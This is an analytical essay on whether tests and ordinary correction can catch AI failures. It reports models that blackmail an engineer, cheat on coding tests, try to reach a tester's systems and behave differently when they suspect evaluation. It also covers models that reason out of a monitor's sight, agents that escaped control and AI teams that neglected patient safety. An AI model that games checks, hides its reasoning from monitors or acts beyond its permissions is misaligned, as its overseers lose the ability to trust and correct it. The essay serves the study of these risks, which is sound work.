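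A damaging agent whose copies nobody can recall is a more realistic danger than a robot uprising. OpenAI was able to stop its research model by locking it away. If the model had been running on hundreds of computers in several countries, investigators would have had to find every one while the agents kept working. In the cases it disclosed in July, Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to copy itself elsewhere.

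Sceptics can answer that the most capable models need a lot of expensive hardware, and that its owners would notice a stranger using it and could switch it off. People could also attack the machine physically, as LeCun suggested in 2019. This argument seems convincing for a model that fills a rack of specialised chips. It will be less convincing if equally capable models come to run on ordinary computers, and it offers no protection against a harm that the owners find profitable.

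Society has been able to recover from every AI failure so far, though some people have suffered irreparable losses. Those who trust ordinary correction see this as evidence that it works. Models have answered questions from hundreds of millions of people for years, agents have escaped control several times, and people have repaired most of the damage within weeks. Critics expected the same record because AI systems were too weak to do anything worse.

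How much the clean record should change anyone's mind depends on what each side predicted. Suppose one person thought an unrecoverable failure was impossible, and another gave it a 2% chance of happening by the end of 2026. The first expected a clean record with certainty, and the second with 98% probability, so someone who began undecided between them should now favour the first only slightly, by 100 to 98. If the second person had instead put the chance at 50%, the ratio would be two to one. The clean record is therefore evidence against the view that disaster was imminent, but almost none against the view that trouble will come only from much more capable systems.

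Critics sometimes point out that a record free of extinction is guaranteed, because no civilisation survives to record its own. The same is not true of a permanent loss of control over human institutions, which they also fear. People would survive that and notice it, and it has not happened so far.

The smaller failures of 2026 are more informative, because the two sides can disagree about why they stayed small. The false tip did no harm because a website marked it as spam, and the malicious package disappeared within about an hour because a software library was checking for malicious code. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly claim both as successes for the ordinary defences they expect to contain AI's mistakes. Hugging Face's alarms also worked, but only after the agents had got in, and its losses were limited partly because the agents were looking for the answers to a test.

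## Do tests of one system hold for its use and for its successors?

Developers test a model to predict things they haven't tested, such as how it will treat customers, how it will work inside a larger product, or how its successor is likely to behave. De Havilland's first fatigue test predicted poorly because the test cabin differed from the cabins that carried passengers. Prediction is harder still with language models, because a model may recognise that it is being tested.

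### Measuring evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise a test. Researchers can measure it by reading the model's written reasoning and counting how often the reasoning mentions a test. Under the scoring rules in *Value Leakage* (2026), hedged remarks such as "this feels like a simulated scenario" count, as do comments about being in a sandbox.

Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses cases where it recognises a test without writing that down. Researchers can instead show a model a mixture of records from tests and from real use, and ask how likely each is to come from a test. The model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record higher than a randomly chosen record from real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. Joe Needham and colleagues tried this in 2025 with 1,000 records from 61 datasets.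 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updates the method with tests from recent system cards. It also measures how easily models recognise each test, so developers can tell which of their results to trust least.

Recent models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion of a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated tester. The Chinese news site iFeng reported that, in one test before its 2026 release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. These figures suggest that testers can no longer assume a model takes a scenario at face value. They don't measure how fast awareness has grown, because the two tests differed and wondering whether a scenario is a test is weaker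 than concluding that it is one.

### Changing what a model believes

Anthropic's blackmail scenario suggests that a model's behavior can depend heavily on whether it thinks it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to work out whether the situation was real before acting. The model blackmailed the engineer in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said the situation was a test.

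If those two rates stay fixed, the result depends on a, the share of runs in which the model thinks it is in a test:

measured rate = 6.5% × a + 55.1% × (1 − a)

A model that suspects it is being tested in half of its test runs would commit blackmail in about 31% of them. If a later version suspected this in 90% of runs, the rate would fall to about 11%. Its developer could easily mistake the drop for a successful repair, although the model would behave exactly as before whenever it believed the situation was real.

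The comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, because the runs may have differed in other ways. To test whether it did, researchers have to change the belief directly. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing patterns in its internal activity that were linked to fake or suspicious situations. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, though Anthropic still judged it better aligned than its predecessors.

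Other researchers train models to give a harmless sign when they detect a test. In 2025, Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to add certain notes to its code only during tests. They then altered the model's internal activity so that it wrote code as it would for a real customer, even when the request contained a cue that it was a test.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that plain instructions worked better than altering the model's internal activity. When researchers told their model the scenario was not an evaluation, its marker almost disappeared on every dataset. Telling the model it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a model can be deployed and tested at the same time. Developers could use such instructions to make tests more informative, but if they keep telling models that tests are real use, later models may learn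 to disbelieve them.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is, if it guesses that the researcher wants to see misbehaviour and plays along. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained to be more sycophantic seemed better at detecting signs of a test. In one small model, strengthening internal features linked to sycophancy increased evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming. Some alarming test results may therefore predict behaviour in real use as poorly as some reassuring ones do.

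More realistic tests would help. In December 2025, OpenAI described tests built from past ChatGPT conversations, which its models recognised as tests much less often than ordinary ones. But developers can replay only the kinds of request that people have already made. No customer is on record as having put a model in charge of a national power grid, for example, and a model suddenly offered that job in a test would have good reason to doubt that the offer was real.

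Mistaking reality for a test is dangerous too, as it was in Anthropic's misconfigured hacking exercises.

### Less for monitors to read

Developers also monitor models in use, often with a second model that reads what the first one does and writes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that make this monitoring possible, using results from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models. It reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

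One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. The institute gave models mathematics problems to solve without written working. iFeng reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models in the comparison could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at controlling what their reasoning contains when testers ask them to. In a simulated exercise, they avoided detection more often than earlier models had.

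The institute did not measure how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use. But OpenAI noticed that its agents wrote much less reasoning after it told them they were being monitored, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind report that their newest models are harder to monitor than earlier ones. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute calls oversight "ever more critical" because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended. It still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

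A safeguard's test results can therefore go out of date along with the model's. OpenAI calculated that reading its agents' reasoning would have given early warning of the Hugging Face attack. This is good evidence about those agents, but weaker evidence about a successor that can plan the same attack while writing down less of its reasoning.

### A better agent with the same proxy

A more capable model may also find ways to score well that its predecessor could not. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied this in 2022 with agents far simpler than today's language models. They wrote proxies for simulated tasks such as controlling traffic, managing an epidemic and giving insulin. They trained agents on each proxy and varied the agents' ability, for example by changing the size of the neural network or the length of training.

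In one task, the agent drove a car that had to join a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks joined the traffic, while those with larger networks stopped before the motorway so that the cars already on it didn't have to slow down.

Suppose there are 20 cars, and letting the last one in slows them all to 50 miles an hour. If the last car stops instead and the other 19 keep driving at 60, the average speed is higher, at 57, but the driver of the stopped car never reaches their destination.

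Pan and his colleagues found that more capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true goal. Sometimes the true score fell abruptly once the agents passed a certain level of ability. Anyone who had tested only the weaker agents and extended the trend would have expected the next one to do well. They also tried to detect the bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one, with mixed results.

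Research on language models first gave a less worrying picture. Also in 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI let one large reward model stand in for the true goal and trained smaller ones to imitate it. In one experiment, a language model wrote many answers to each question, and the researchers kept the answer that the small reward model rated highest. The true score changed roughly as

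S = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score rises until d = α/2β and is back where it started at α/β, while the proxy score keeps rising. A larger language model did not over-optimise the proxy noticeably more than a smaller one. The danger came from how hard the researchers optimised, and they could see the turning point because they had the true score.

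Results from later tests of more capable models look more like Pan's. In 2025, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one version, and stronger models generally cheated more.

The UK AI Security Institute found an extreme example by accident. It had misconfigured a hacking test so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems. The attempt set off an alarm and caused no damage.

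People can also become less reliable judges of a model's answers. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF could make wrong answers more convincing without making the model more accurate. After RLHF, the share of incorrect answers that people accepted when checking under a time limit rose by about 24 percentage points in a reading task and 18 points in a programming task. If a developer trains the next model on such judgements, these errors become part of its objective.

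But Pan and his colleagues kept each proxy fixed while the agents improved, whereas AI companies revise theirs. A capable successor can cheat less than earlier models, as Mythos 5.1 did in some respects, if the repairs keep up with its abilities. The developer still needs new tests to find out whether they have.

### From one agent to a team

Companies can also change a system without changing the model, by having several copies work together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. A missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

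No program could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. A program that stayed within the $1,000 limit could treat only 14 patients, so it would catch at most half the cases. The task therefore showed which goal the builders put first.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did, missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 but only 5 for the older Opus 4.1.

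More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models, so a team that gets a good result on one job has little evidence about the next.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to check whether the finished program was safe, and when they noticed a problem, they more often ignored it or treated it as somebody else's job. A single agent had no teammate to leave the problem to. Agents in teams also had some reason to keep to their own parts, since agents that exceed their instructions can do harm too.

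Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any part of the program.

This is a good example of test-and-fix working, because the researchers found a fault, traced much of it to a cause and repaired it without endangering a patient. They treated the single agent's choice as the standard, although a hospital with a fixed budget might reasonably choose a different balance. But a company that had tested only single agents would have had no reason to look for the problem.

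### Faults that surface after the next release

Anthropic's first search missed a January 2026 attack that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and did not find the attack until August, after it had also released Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

Another fault took longer to find. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of the same name, mentions an eleven-month gap in the filters against chemical and biological misuse that Anthropic did not notice at the time.

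Mythos 5 appeared in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. If a company releases a model every three months, two successors will be out before anyone finds a fault that takes seven months to detect. Investigators then have to check whether the newer models inherited the fault. If so, the repair has to cover several models. Otherwise, the finding applies only to a model that many customers have already stopped using.

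Faster releases cause difficulty mainly with faults that are rare, private or hidden in records that nobody has read. They matter much less for faults that users notice at once, such as the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

AI can help people read those records. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the search. A person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would need more than 380 years of full-time work. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. However, it was checking the work of other Claude models and might share their blind spots.

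### Agents that do the research

Automation can speed up both development and testing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work.

The agents also needed less help as the year went on. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share they completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

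These gains won't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will delay the rest, and experiments still need computing power.

There is a good case that automated researchers will also improve safety. They can write more tests, search for the causes of faults and try many repairs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that runs finished models, where they failed 75% of the time. If agents learn to check work before they learn to do all of it, testing may speed up first. But it is easier to confirm that an agent has spotted a stalled training run than that it has correctly judged another model's aims.

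The time left for repairs depends on how fast testing is relative to development. Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop a model and six to find its serious faults. If automation makes both four times as fast, development takes three months and testing takes six weeks, which leaves half the cycle for repairs. If testing becomes only twice as fast, it takes all three months and leaves no time for repairs.

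Researchers can't speed up some tests much, however many agents they have. If a chatbot harms people only after they have confided in it for six months, the harm takes about six months to observe. Researchers can simulate the conversations in an afternoon, but only by assuming they already know how people would react.

OpenAI hopes automated research will help solve alignment, but says it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Restricting one model can leave the rest of development running. In August, OpenAI required researchers to use Astra only in more secure environments. According to its records, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it examined fell by 59% the following week, but larger allocations to other models offset about 85% of the drop. A rule meant to give testers more time would need to account for this shift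 to other models.

### METR's doubts about a low risk

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

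The reviewers thought Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

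If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, its safety gives no reassurance about more capable models.

METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged hidden misaligned reasoning unlikely in Claude Opus 4, based partly on knowledge of previous models and partly on Opus 4's limited capabilities.

METR (2026) also relied on experience from public use when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 in March. It agreed that the risk was very low, but worried that evaluation awareness had weakened the alignment tests. It said it would have been less confident if people had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew then about the attack that January. METR's statement about public use was still correct, because the attack happened in a test, but the model's full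 record was worse than either organization knew.

It is also becoming harder to show that a model's capabilities are limited. Models had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy that the tests could no longer show how capable they were. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff for its February 2026 report, as METR noted in a separate review. By November, METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, though it still agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

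### How closely each model resembles the last

Those who trust ordinary correction can reply that experience carries over from one model to the next, as it did between similar airliners, because a new version usually shares much of its training data and many of its methods with the one before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise argues that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe, hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones, but it acknowledges that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

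Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers measure progress. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger language models had improved smoothly under a different score. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
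| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |

Measuring the steps within a task shows steady progress and lets evaluators forecast the rest, whereas counting only finished tasks makes a model seem to go from useless to dangerous in a few versions. This supports the sceptics' view that there will be warning, at least for dangers that people have already broken into steps. It helps less with dangers that nobody is measuring, such as a new way of getting round a reward.

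Developers could check the sceptics' claim by predicting each new model's results from those of earlier models and publishing how far off the predictions were. The UK AI Security Institute has done something close to this. In May 2026, it described how oversight of AI was likely to erode, and by December its tests of new models had confirmed much of that forecast. The institute knew from earlier models what to look for, but some of the changes came sooner than it expected.
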